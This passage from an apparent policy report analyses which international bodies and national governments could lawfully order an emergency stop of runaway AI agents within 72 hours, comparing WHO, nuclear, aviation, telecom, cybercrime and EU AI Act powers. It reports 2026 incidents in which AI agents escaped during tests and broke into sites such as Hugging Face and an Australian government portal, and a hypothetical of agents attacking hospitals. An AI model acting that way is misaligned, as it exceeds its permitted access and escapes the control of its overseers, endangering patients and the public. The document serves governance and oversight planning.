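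- 22–23 January: The Emergency Committee meets and is almost evenly split. Tedros does not declare an emergency. Wuhan goes into lockdown.
- 30 January: The committee meets again and supports a declaration, and Tedros makes it the same day. The WHO has counted 7,818 confirmed cases, 82 of them outside China.

The declaration came 30 days after the notice in Wuhan. In 2021 an independent panel led by former heads of government Helen Clark of New Zealand and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia concluded that Tedros could have declared the emergency on 22 January. Declaring it eight days earlier might have helped, but the panel also found that many governments did little in February, after the declaration. The WHO was still much faster than the Security Council, which took 100 days to agree on a resolution about the pandemic.

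States were also slow to meet the duties that do bind them. In early February 2020, Tedros complained that the WHO had received complete reports on only 38 per cent of the 176 known cases outside China, and said some rich countries were among the slowest.

Countries have complied less well with travel advice. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–2016, the WHO advised against general bans on travel. Rhymer and Speare (2017) checked the policies of 187 countries and found that 58 (31 per cent) had exceeded or disregarded this advice. Forty-three had barred foreigners who had recently been in the worst-affected countries. On 30 January 2020, the WHO advised against restricting travel and trade because of COVID-19. By 20 April, according to the UN's tourism agency, every destination in the world had travel restrictions.

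Ignoring the advice isn't always a mistake. Some islands that closed their borders early in 2020, such as New Zealand, kept the virus out for long periods, and researchers still disagree about how much travel bans help elsewhere. These numbers show what to expect when governments are frightened and the international advice is to hold back. Advice to shut down a profitable AI model would meet a different kind of resistance, so the 31 per cent is not a forecast. It does suggest that a large minority of states may ignore the advice even when almost all states belong to the system.

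Restrictions can also hurt countries that report outbreaks promptly. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus to the WHO on 24 November 2021. Britain announced a ban on flights from the region the next day, and dozens of other countries soon imposed their own restrictions. A government that expects this has a reason to delay its next report, even if it is legally required to make one. A government whose leading AI company has just lost control of its agents has the same reason to delay reporting it.

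On 13 August 2024, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, declared mpox a continental emergency. The WHO's director-general declared an international one the next day. The African declaration may have forced the WHO to act. Many African health officials remembered 2014, when the WHO waited until August to declare an emergency over an Ebola outbreak that it had reported in March. Having a second agency that can declare an emergency is useful if the first hesitates, though the two could also issue conflicting advice. For mpox, they agreed on a joint plan in September.

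Neither declaration produced vaccines by itself. Both agencies had too little vaccine, money and staff of their own and had to rely on donors. The first large shipment, of almost 100,000 doses, reached the Democratic Republic of the Congo on 5 September 2024, and vaccination began a month later.

The system's fastest recent response came in May 2026, during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Uganda reported its first confirmed case on 15 May. Tedros consulted both countries' health ministers and declared an emergency early on 17 May, before the expert committee had met. He said that no Director-General had done this before (WHO, 2026, transcript). The committee met on 19 May and agreed. The WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) records Tedros's finding that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency and advises that "no country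 should close its borders".

The WHO published its own advice with the declaration, and the formal temporary recommendations followed on 22 May, according to its *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The global alert came two days after a confirmed case abroad, which is fast enough for the test case. Both governments helped by cooperating, and Tedros thanked them for their frankness. But the virus had been circulating undetected for some time, and by 16 May there were 80 suspected deaths in one Congolese province.

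Declaring an emergency did not end the outbreak. After a second committee meeting in August, Tedros decided that the emergency was continuing, as another WHO (2026) report records. The WHO was still updating its recommendations in late November.

### Would the rules apply to AI?

The International Health Regulations would apply if an AI system helped somebody cause an outbreak. They define a disease as an illness or medical condition that could significantly harm people, "irrespective of origin or source", so they cover a virus whether it came from a bat, a laboratory accident or a terrorist who designed it with a chatbot. When the United States accepted the Regulations, it stated its understanding that states must report deliberate releases as well as natural outbreaks, although Iran objected that most governments had refused to put this into the text.

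But the WHO would be dealing with the disease, not the AI system. Its temporary recommendations could cover infected travellers or contaminated cargo, but it could hardly use them to ask a company to withdraw the model that had helped design the virus. The Regulations define goods as "tangible products", which leaves out software, and their definition of a health measure excludes law enforcement and security measures. The company's home government would have to deal with the model under its own laws.

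The agents in the test case are harder to bring under the Regulations. They arguably create a public health risk, because they are breaking into hospitals and patients may die. The Regulations define such a risk broadly, as the likelihood of an event that may harm the health of human populations. But a public health emergency of international concern must also endanger other states "through the international spread of disease", and here only the software is spreading across borders. A lawyer could stretch the wording to cover this, but the Director-General would probably not risk the WHO's credibility on that reading, especially while the United States accuses the organization of overreach.

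Past practice supports the narrow reading. For years, criminals have attacked hospitals with ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays. Tedros told the Security Council in November 2024 how dangerous these attacks were for patients, but no Director-General has declared an international emergency over one.

An AI emergency could be only partly a health emergency, for example if agents disabled water treatment plants and caused cholera in several countries. The Regulations would cover the cholera, and the WHO could send doctors and warn neighbouring countries, but it would need another organization to deal with the agents. Article 14 requires the WHO to coordinate with whichever international body is mainly responsible for an event, as it would with the International Atomic Energy Agency after a radiation accident, but no body has that responsibility for AI agents.

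### Rules of this kind in the test case

The current Regulations fail the first test in all three variants because the WHO has no authority over the agents. It is still worth asking how an AI agency with the same powers would do.

In Variant 1, rules of this kind would work quite well for raising the alarm. State A cooperates, so the head of the agency could declare an emergency within hours and send the warning to an office in every country that is staffed around the clock. The agency would issue the other four orders as recommendations. Willing governments could act at once, without waiting for diplomats in New York to agree on a text. But a host government without a suitable law would be no better off than after a General Assembly resolution.

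In Variant 2, state A refuses to cooperate and might use all 48 hours of consultation. It could not postpone the committee's meeting or veto the declaration, so the alert could still go out on the third day. An AI agency would need a shorter consultation period, perhaps a few hours. The declaration would embarrass state A, but its company could lawfully keep the agents running. If state A had opted out beforehand, it would not have to answer the agency's questions.

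The procedure has an advantage in Variant 3 because the Director-General can declare an emergency without saying who caused the outbreak. Tedros did this in January 2020, without settling where the virus had come from. An AI official could likewise declare that agents were attacking hospitals and leave others to find out whether state A or its rival had released them, although both governments might still withhold the logs.

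The Director-General's declaration can have binding effects without being an order if governments and companies agree in advance on what they will do once it comes. American quarantine rules adopted in 2017 listed a WHO declaration among the events that could count as a public health emergency under US law. The Pandemic Agreement would go further. Drug companies that join its sharing system would sign contracts with the WHO committing them to make about a fifth of their vaccine production available to it in a pandemic emergency, at least half of that as a donation.

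Cloud companies could sign similar contracts, promising to lock listed accounts and disconnect listed servers as soon as an AI agency declared an emergency. These contracts would bind the machines' owners directly and work much faster than a resolution that five governments still had to turn into national law. But drug companies would join partly to get access to pathogen samples, and it isn't clear what an AI agency could offer cloud companies in return for signing. State A could also forbid its own companies to sign.

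## Can any other international body order an emergency stop?

The WHO can raise an alarm about a disease, but it has no authority over AI agents. Other international systems deal with nuclear accidents, unsafe aircraft, telecommunications and cyberattacks, but most of them help governments warn each other and leave each government to decide whether to stop anything. The exception is the European Union (EU), which has been able to enforce its rules on AI models since August 2026 and can order a company to withdraw a model, though only from the European market.

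### Nuclear accidents

After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told no other country for two days, until radiation had set off alarms at a nuclear plant in Sweden. Governments then wrote two treaties unusually fast, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted both on 26 September. The treaty on warnings took effect a month later because only three states had to accept it first, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The treaty on assistance took effect in February 1987 and has 128 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020).

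The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires states to warn others of an accident but gives the IAEA no power to shut down a reactor. A state that has an accident must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and every state that the radiation may reach. It must then supply details such as the likely cause, the expected course and the protective measures it has taken. The IAEA passes the warning on, and every party must have a contact point available at all times.

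The duty also covers only releases that cross or may cross a border and could matter for another state's radiological safety. The government of the country where the accident happened is the first to judge whether a release qualifies. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a radioactive metal, ruthenium-106, but no government reported an accident. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, most likely to Russia's Mayak nuclear complex, though Russia denied being the source. The doses elsewhere in Europe were harmless, so the duty may not have applied. A government whose AI company had lost control of its agents could similarly say in the first few days that the harm abroad was too small to report.

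Under the assistance treaty, help comes only when a government asks for it, and the party it asks must decide promptly but may refuse. Under the text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), the government that asked stays in charge of the work on its territory. Two details would be worth copying for AI. Parties tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could send. A state that receives help also normally gives up the right to sue the helpers and handles other people's claims against them, although it can opt out of this rule when it joins. Without such protection, a foreign engineer might hesitate to work on a hospital's network.

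Neither treaty covers AI agents unless they cause a radioactive release. A version written for AI would be useful in Variant 1 but would do little in Variant 2, where state A would not ask for help. It would also need to bind companies, because a government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. Governments supervise nuclear plants closely and usually hear about accidents quickly, but OpenAI had a record of the Medicare break-in for about a month before it told Australia.

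### Unsafe aircraft

The International Civil Aviation Organization, another UN agency, sets safety standards for air travel but cannot ground an aircraft. Each country certifies the aircraft on its own register and controls its own airspace, so the power to ground them belongs to national regulators. Most European governments have handed part of that power to a joint body, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency.

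In March 2019, regulators grounded a whole model of aircraft, Boeing's 737 MAX, within a few days:

- 10 March: An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashes shortly after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Another had crashed off Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189.
- 11 March: China and Indonesia ground the model. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, says it is still airworthy.
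- 12 March: Singapore, Australia, Britain and others ban it from their airspace. The European agency suspends flights from that evening.
- 13 March: Canada bans it, and the United States grounds it a few hours later.

The worldwide fleet of 387 aircraft was out of service within about three and a half days of the crash and less than three days after China's order. No international body had to coordinate this.

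The case is encouraging for Variant 2. Boeing's home country is a permanent member of the Security Council, and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, defended the aircraft for two days, but other governments banned it anyway. The agency reversed its position after new satellite data and evidence from the crash site suggested that the two accidents were similar.

AI agents would be much harder to stop than planes. Every aviation regulator already had the legal power to act, a register of aircraft, and airlines that were used to obeying it. The instruction was simple, and anyone could check whether a plane was still flying. Unlike a grounded plane, an AI agent also doesn't stay where it is. In the United States, these emergency powers belong to long-established agencies. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) describes how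 the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents, the Federal Aviation Administration changes the rules afterwards, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles incidents at reactors. Few countries, if any, have a regulator with similar experience of AI.

### Telecommunications

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for communications networks, which AI agents depend on. Article 34 of its constitution, a treaty that almost every state has joined, recognizes each state's right to cut off private communications that appear dangerous to its security or contrary to its laws. Under Article 35, a state can also suspend international services, completely or only for certain connections, if it immediately informs the other members through the ITU's Secretary-General.

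Agents that are breaking into hospitals would easily meet the test in Article 34, so a host government could disconnect them without violating the ITU treaty. But each government decides for itself, and the Secretary-General only relays notice that a service has stopped.

A government that controls its network operators can act quickly. On the night of 27 January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's main internet providers went offline within about half an hour on the government's orders. The five-day shutdown cut off banks and businesses as well as protesters. An order against AI agents would have to be far more precise, because the hospitals under attack also need their connections.

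The ITU sometimes asks a government to restrain a company. In 2024, its Radio Regulations Board urged the United States and Norway to have the satellite internet service Starlink disable terminals operating in Iran without a licence. Iranians were still using Starlink the following year. An ITU request that state A switch off its company's agents would probably have no more effect.

### Cyberattacks

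To deal with cyberattacks, governments have mostly set up lists of people to call. The UN's directory, which opened in May 2024, has diplomatic and technical contacts from more than a hundred states. Joining is voluntary, and a government that receives a message through it has no legal duty to act.

In 2025, the General Assembly also set up a permanent forum on cybersecurity, the Global Mechanism, to replace a series of temporary groups, as the Stimson Center notes. The forum decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Its task is to discuss rules for how governments behave, not to manage incidents.

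Police have stronger rules under the Budapest Convention of 2001, a cybercrime treaty with about 80 parties. It requires each party to keep a contact point available day and night. If one party asks, another must quickly preserve stored computer data for at least 60 days, which gives investigators time to formally request it. The first of the five emergency orders, to preserve the evidence, therefore already has a partly binding basis. But a state can refuse if it believes the request would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests, and state A would surely claim this in Variant 2.

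A request to seize a server would have to go through ordinary legal assistance between governments, which often takes months. Another obstacle is that the convention deals with crimes, and it is unclear whether anyone commits one when AI agents break into a system without being told to. The police could still open an investigation before they knew whether a person was responsible.

China and Russia have not joined the Budapest Convention. Both signed the newer UN convention on cybercrime, which has a similar network of contacts. The UN convention had 72 signatures after its opening ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, according to Security Council Report. The United States did not sign in Hanoi, and the convention takes effect only after 40 states ratify it. In an emergency, American and Chinese investigators would probably have to rely on other channels.

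### The European Union

The EU can already give an AI company a binding order. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can handle many kinds of task. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must address risks that include hacking and the loss of human control. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission makes the decisions itself, and no government can veto them.

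Its strongest powers are in Article 93 of the Act. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can "request" that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. The word sounds like an invitation, but the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that could be more than €9 billion, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

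The usual procedure is slow. The AI Office prefers to begin with technical talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls "a first tool of choice". The office can then demand documents, have experts test the model and hold more talks before it requests a measure. Before imposing a fine, it must give the company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings.

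Article 5(3) of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also provides an emergency procedure. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach of the Act. The regulation sets no minimum waiting period for such an order, so the Commission could legally issue one within the 72 hours of the test case.

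The emergency procedure has applied since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, and the Commission does not appear to have used it yet. A company could challenge the procedure in court, because Article 93 does not mention interim measures and an implementing regulation is supposed to fill in a law's details, not add powers. But a lawsuit would not automatically suspend an order.

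The Commission's record with similar powers is mixed. In 2019, it took almost four months to impose interim measures on the chipmaker Broadcom in a competition case. In April 2024, under the EU's law on online platforms, it gave TikTok two days to argue against the suspension of a scheme that paid users to watch videos, and TikTok suspended it on the second day. A credible threat can therefore work within the test case's time limit, at least when the company has little to lose by giving in.

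The Commission has handled the AI incidents of 2026 much more slowly. OpenAI made the Hugging Face intrusion public on 21 July, and by 31 July the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, a spokesperson said the Commission could withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies and had not opened formal proceedings (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

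In the Commission's defence, OpenAI had stopped the agents before the new powers took effect, so the emergency was already over. The AI Office is also understaffed. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation to increase the staff for this work to at least 160 by 2030.

The Commission also depends on companies to tell it about incidents. The Act requires them to report serious ones "without undue delay". By early September, OpenAI had reported its agents' takeover of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). But it had filed no formal report on RubyGems when Euractiv published *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

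A bigger legal problem is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers therefore doubt it covers agents that escape during a test. Stanciuc reports, however, that people familiar with the Commission's plans think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Until the Commission or a court settles this, officials could lose much of the 72 hours arguing about whether they are allowed to act.

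Even a lawful order might not stop the agents. Withdrawing a model from the European market stops customers there from using it, but the agents that entered Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, which might include ending a test, but under Article 93 it normally evaluates the model first. Its powers over models apply to their developers, not to the owners of rented servers, so if some of the five host countries in the test case were EU members, their governments would have to use other laws to disconnect the machines.

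In Variant 2, state A could not veto the Commission's order, but it could retaliate. The Next Web reports that the United States threatened tariffs after the EU fined Google. A company that makes a lot of money in Europe might obey anyway, as TikTok did, while one with few European customers would lose little by ignoring the order. The EU would have the most influence if state A were France, the only permanent member of the Security Council that belongs to the EU, because a French company could not easily escape EU courts.

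Variant 3 is slightly easier for the Commission than for the Security Council, because the Act also requires developers of the most advanced models to protect them against theft and misuse. Even if a rival had hijacked the agents, the Commission might find the company's security inadequate without deciding which government was telling the truth.

### Where the power to stop things lies

Even after Chernobyl and COVID-19, governments in each of these systems have been more willing to share information than to take orders from an outsider. The EU can go further because its members had already given it authority over their common market and accepted its courts' rulings. A worldwide AI body would start with neither, and the states with the leading AI companies would have the most reason to refuse it such authority.

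The 737 MAX case suggests a more realistic approach. If every country gave a regulator the power to disconnect servers and ban models, these regulators could all act within days of a shared alert, without the consent of the company's home government. This would still depend on every host country acting.

It would also leave a company's agents able to keep running on the company's own computers in state A. Foreign bans likewise could not stop the 737 MAX from flying within the United States, where airlines kept using it until the US regulator grounded it.

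## What may states do without international authorization?

In the test case, the fastest binding order would be one that a government gives to a company or data centre on its own territory. No other state can veto it, and a court can punish anyone who ignores it. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced that OpenAI had to stop processing Italians' personal data. Within about a day, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy but kept it running in other countries.

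In Variant 1, state A could order its company to halt the agents within hours, and each host government could cut off the servers in its territory. Some countries have general emergency laws that would help. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations almost at once if something threatens serious disruption to communications or health services, though no British government has used that power, even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

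### What can Washington order?

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government review new models for security risks before release, but taking part is voluntary, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*. In an emergency, officials would have to rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes:

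- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. The threat must come wholly or largely from abroad, which probably rules out an accident at an American company.
- The Communications Act lets the president close wire communication facilities in a war or under the threat of one. Congress added this power in 1942, and lawyers disagree about whether it extends to the internet.
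- The Defense Production Act of 1950 is mainly a way to make companies produce things sooner. President Joe Biden used it in 2023 to require reports on the most powerful models, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025.
- Judges can issue warrants quickly. In April 2021, the FBI used one to delete hackers' software from hundreds of privately owned servers without asking the owners first. A warrant requires evidence of a crime, though, which may be missing if nobody told the agents to break in.

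None of these clearly allows an official to make an American company withdraw its own model. In practice, the president would call the company's chief executive, who would probably agree. A company that refused could ask a judge to suspend any order to withdraw the model, and the government's lawyers would have to defend the order with statutes that barely apply.

Some states have gone further than Congress, but mainly on reporting. Zhang and colleagues describe a California law that requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours, the same time the test case allows for the entire response. Neither law expressly empowers officials to switch off a model. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut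 their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

In October 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, proposed enforceable federal safety standards and independent audits, according to Prokerala's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026). Such standards would make an emergency less likely, but Congress would still need to name an official who can order a stop.

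Washington has some influence over servers abroad because many run on American chips. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The owner of such a data centre might drop a customer at Washington's request to protect its future supply of chips. This pressure works best on companies that plan to keep buying them.

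### What can Beijing order?

China has planned for AI emergencies more openly. Zhang and colleagues report that the country's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery phases. In September 2025, a national standards committee applied those phases to generative AI in guidelines that sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The following month, an update to the Cybersecurity Law added language on monitoring AI risks.

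Chinese regulators have also shown that they can act against a large company within days. On 2 July 2021, two days after the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York, the internet regulator opened a security review of the company and barred it from registering new users. On 4 July, the regulator ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. People who already had the app could keep using it.

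China's gaps are more in preparation than in power. Zhang and colleagues find that existing rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, while measures to prepare for a catastrophe remain underdeveloped. The emergency guidelines are not binding. China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public and exempt internal research, so they might not apply to agents that escape during a test. (The EU's AI Act has a similar gap.) Chinese companies also publish many of their best models for anyone to download, and Beijing cannot recall copies from computers in other countries.

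### A direct line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China could each act sooner if they warned each other. Just before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, their economic officials held talks in New York on early warnings about AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. On 25 September, the last day of the visit, the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. China published its own text the next day.

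The American and Chinese texts of the AI agreement, both quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. Washington calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, while Beijing calls it AI. Each text has one sentence creating a dialogue on risks and benefits, one scheduling the next exchange for November, and one agreeing to "establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which contains the Chinese text, separately states that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

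Neither text defines an incident or specifies how serious one must be before a government has to report it. The governments also did not name the offices that would operate the channel, set a time limit for a reply or agree on what either side would do after a warning, so a government could follow both texts and still say nothing for a week.

The channel was still unfinished in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an American audience that the two sides were building it to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, Sputnik reported on 11 November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that it would cover incidents with each country's own models and that the governments also planned to compare how they test advanced models. Five days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds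 Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements had not explained who would staff the line.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails", but neither government seems to have published any. The clearest new point was Bessent's statement to CNBC that both leaders wanted a human involved in every major military decision. That might prevent one kind of disaster, but it has little to do with reporting a company's runaway agents.

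By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was open, and there was no public sign that it had carried a warning. Calling it a failure after ten weeks would be unfair, but an official in Beijing who learned of a dangerous incident tomorrow would probably have to use the ordinary diplomatic contacts that existed before September.

Relying on trade officials may also cause trouble. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). It helps that these officials know one another and meet often, but a quarrel about tariffs or chips could interrupt the AI talks. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) already expect the latest chip restrictions to test relations.

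### What earlier hotlines achieved

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take half a day to arrive. The two governments opened a direct teletype line in August 1963. During the Six-Day War of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft to help. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet leadership what the aircraft were doing, so that nobody in Moscow would mistake them for the start of an American attack. A government about to shut down AI agents might need to send the same kind of message.

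The line worked because both sides wanted to talk. In February 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, but China declined. China had already suspended several military contacts the previous August, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. It agreed to restore them only in November 2023. Beijing has tended to treat such contacts as a sign of good relations, and so to withdraw them when relations are bad.

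A hotline can also carry bad information. In February 2018, several hundred fighters allied with the Syrian government advanced on a base where American troops were stationed. US officers called their Russian counterparts on a line set up to avoid clashes in Syria, and the Russians said the fighters were not theirs. Russian mercenaries were among them, and American air strikes killed many. State A could give a similar answer about its company's agents, perhaps sincerely. OpenAI itself took more than two weeks in July to understand what its agents were doing.

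The closest precedent is the cyber agreement that President Barack Obama and Xi reached in September 2015. Each side promised to respond to the other's requests for help with malicious activity coming from its territory, and they agreed on a hotline for problems with those requests. The agreement was more specific than the 2026 texts, but the talks lapsed within a few years as relations worsened.

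In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, call for regular contact between the two governments. Regular use of the AI channel matters because it shows each side who will answer. The channel should probably carry a weekly test message and a monthly report of a minor incident, even during tariff disputes.

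### Should two governments handle it alone?

The case for a two-power arrangement is mostly practical. State A is most likely to be the United States or China, and either can give orders to its own companies. Two governments can agree on a procedure much faster than 193 can. A two-power arrangement may also be the only one that both would accept. According to Nextgov, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said the White House is "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but is discussing how to coordinate with other countries on specific harms.

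But the victims of the 2026 incidents included an Australian government portal, and the agents collected from London councils' websites, among other places. The channel would not have warned Australia or Britain unless someone in Washington or Beijing had chosen to pass the message on. In the test case, five host governments must cut off servers, which they can't do without the list. The two leading AI powers would also share an interest in keeping an embarrassing accident quiet.

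If Washington warned Beijing about a Chinese company's agents, the published texts would not require Beijing to stop them. The channel would be much more useful if both governments agreed to forward each alert to every affected state within a few hours and to begin issuing domestic orders at the same time. Neither promise would require a new organization or give another country a veto.

### Making state A act

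If state A refuses, other governments can start with retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts that need no special legal justification. They may block traffic from the company's networks at their own borders, ban its products or refuse its executives visas, unless a trade or other treaty forbids it. Blocking traffic could protect a hospital, but it might also cut off other services the hospital buys from the same cloud company.

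Breaking into a machine in another country is harder to justify legally. Governments would probably cite the four rules below. The first sets out what state A owes its neighbours, and the other three may excuse or permit an act that would otherwise be unlawful.

| Rule | After an accident? | If a private company is responsible? | If attribution is disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty not to let territory be used to harm others | Yes, once the state knows | Yes | Yes, if the location is clear |
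| Countermeasures | Only if the state then fails in a duty | Only for the state's own failure | Possible, but a mistake makes them unlawful |
| Necessity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-defence | Probably not | Lawyers disagree | Only with strong proof |

The duty in the first row comes from the Corfu Channel case. In October 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the channel, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody. The Court said that every state is obliged "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" to violate the rights of others.

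This duty fits AI agents well because it covers accidents and the actions of private companies, and the victims need to show only where the agents are running, not who released them. State A must take the steps it reasonably can, but it does not have to guarantee success. A government with legal power over the company can usually do a good deal. The duty starts when the state knows, or should have known, so a detailed warning from the affected governments would make it hard for State A to plead ignorance.

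Governments disagree about whether the duty is legally binding for harm done through computer networks. France, Germany and the Netherlands say that it is, while Britain, Israel and the United States have expressed doubts. The UN's voluntary 2015 rules for cyberspace say only that states "should" observe it. Even where the duty binds, breaking it makes state A liable but does not stop the agents. Compensation can also come late, as it did from Albania, which did not settle until the 1990s.

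The Corfu case also limits what a victim state may do in response. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's permission, partly to secure the mines as evidence before anyone could remove them. The Court found that this violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Britain was right about the mines and needed the evidence.

### Countermeasures

A state that suffers from another state's unlawful act may break some of its own obligations towards that state in order to make it stop. These responses are called countermeasures. The usual source for the rules is a set of articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as binding custom. The main conditions are these:

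1. The other state must have broken an international obligation. An accident at a private company is not enough, because a state does not normally answer for what private companies do unless it directs or controls them.
2. The injured state must first call on the other to comply. Normally it must also announce what it plans to do and offer to negotiate, though it can skip this second step if it has to act urgently.
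3. The response must be proportionate to the injury, should be reversible where possible, and must end when the other state complies.
4. It may not involve the use of force or violate basic human rights.

In Variant 2, state A knows about the agents and shields the company. If the duty not to harm others applies online, shielding the company is the unlawful act that countermeasures require. An affected government might then suspend a trade commitment, or remotely disable the listed servers in state A in a way that an engineer could undo. Suspending a trade commitment puts pressure on a state slowly, so it would probably have no effect within 72 hours.

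A state may aim countermeasures only at the state that broke its obligation. If some of the agents run on rented machines in a country that is trying to help, an affected government can't use state A's misconduct to justify breaking into those machines. Governments disagree about whether countries that have suffered no harm may join in. Estonia has said they may, at least for cyberattacks, and France has said they may not. A General Assembly recommendation could make joint action easier to defend politically, but it would not settle whether those countries may legally take part.

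A government that acts on mistaken evidence has no excuse. If it turns out that the rival hijacked the agents and state A did all it could, the countermeasure itself breached international law.

### Necessity

Necessity is the legal plea that best fits an accident, because it does not require anyone to have done wrong. Under Article 25 of the same articles, a state may rely on it if breaking an obligation is the "only way" to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The act must not seriously damage an essential interest of the state owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. A state that helped cause the danger cannot use the plea.

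The standard example of a state acting without international authorization is Britain's response to an oil spill. In March 1967, the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Cornwall, just outside British waters, and began to leak. Salvage crews tried to refloat it, but it broke up eight days after running aground. Britain then bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. No government protested, even though the ship was foreign and privately owned and the spill was an accident. Two years later, states agreed on a treaty that allows coastal countries to take such measures on the high seas. At least one proposed AI treaty would similarly allow protective actions.

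The comparison with the *Torrey Canyon* is encouraging but limited, because the ship was a wreck on the high seas. Destroying a working data centre inside another country could easily damage an essential interest there, since it holds the data of many uninvolved customers, possibly including that country's own hospitals.

The "only way" condition also means that necessity does not cover a foreign government that breaks into a server if the host government would have disconnected it after a telephone call. A government that respects this condition has to spend part of the 72 hours asking the host to disconnect the server.

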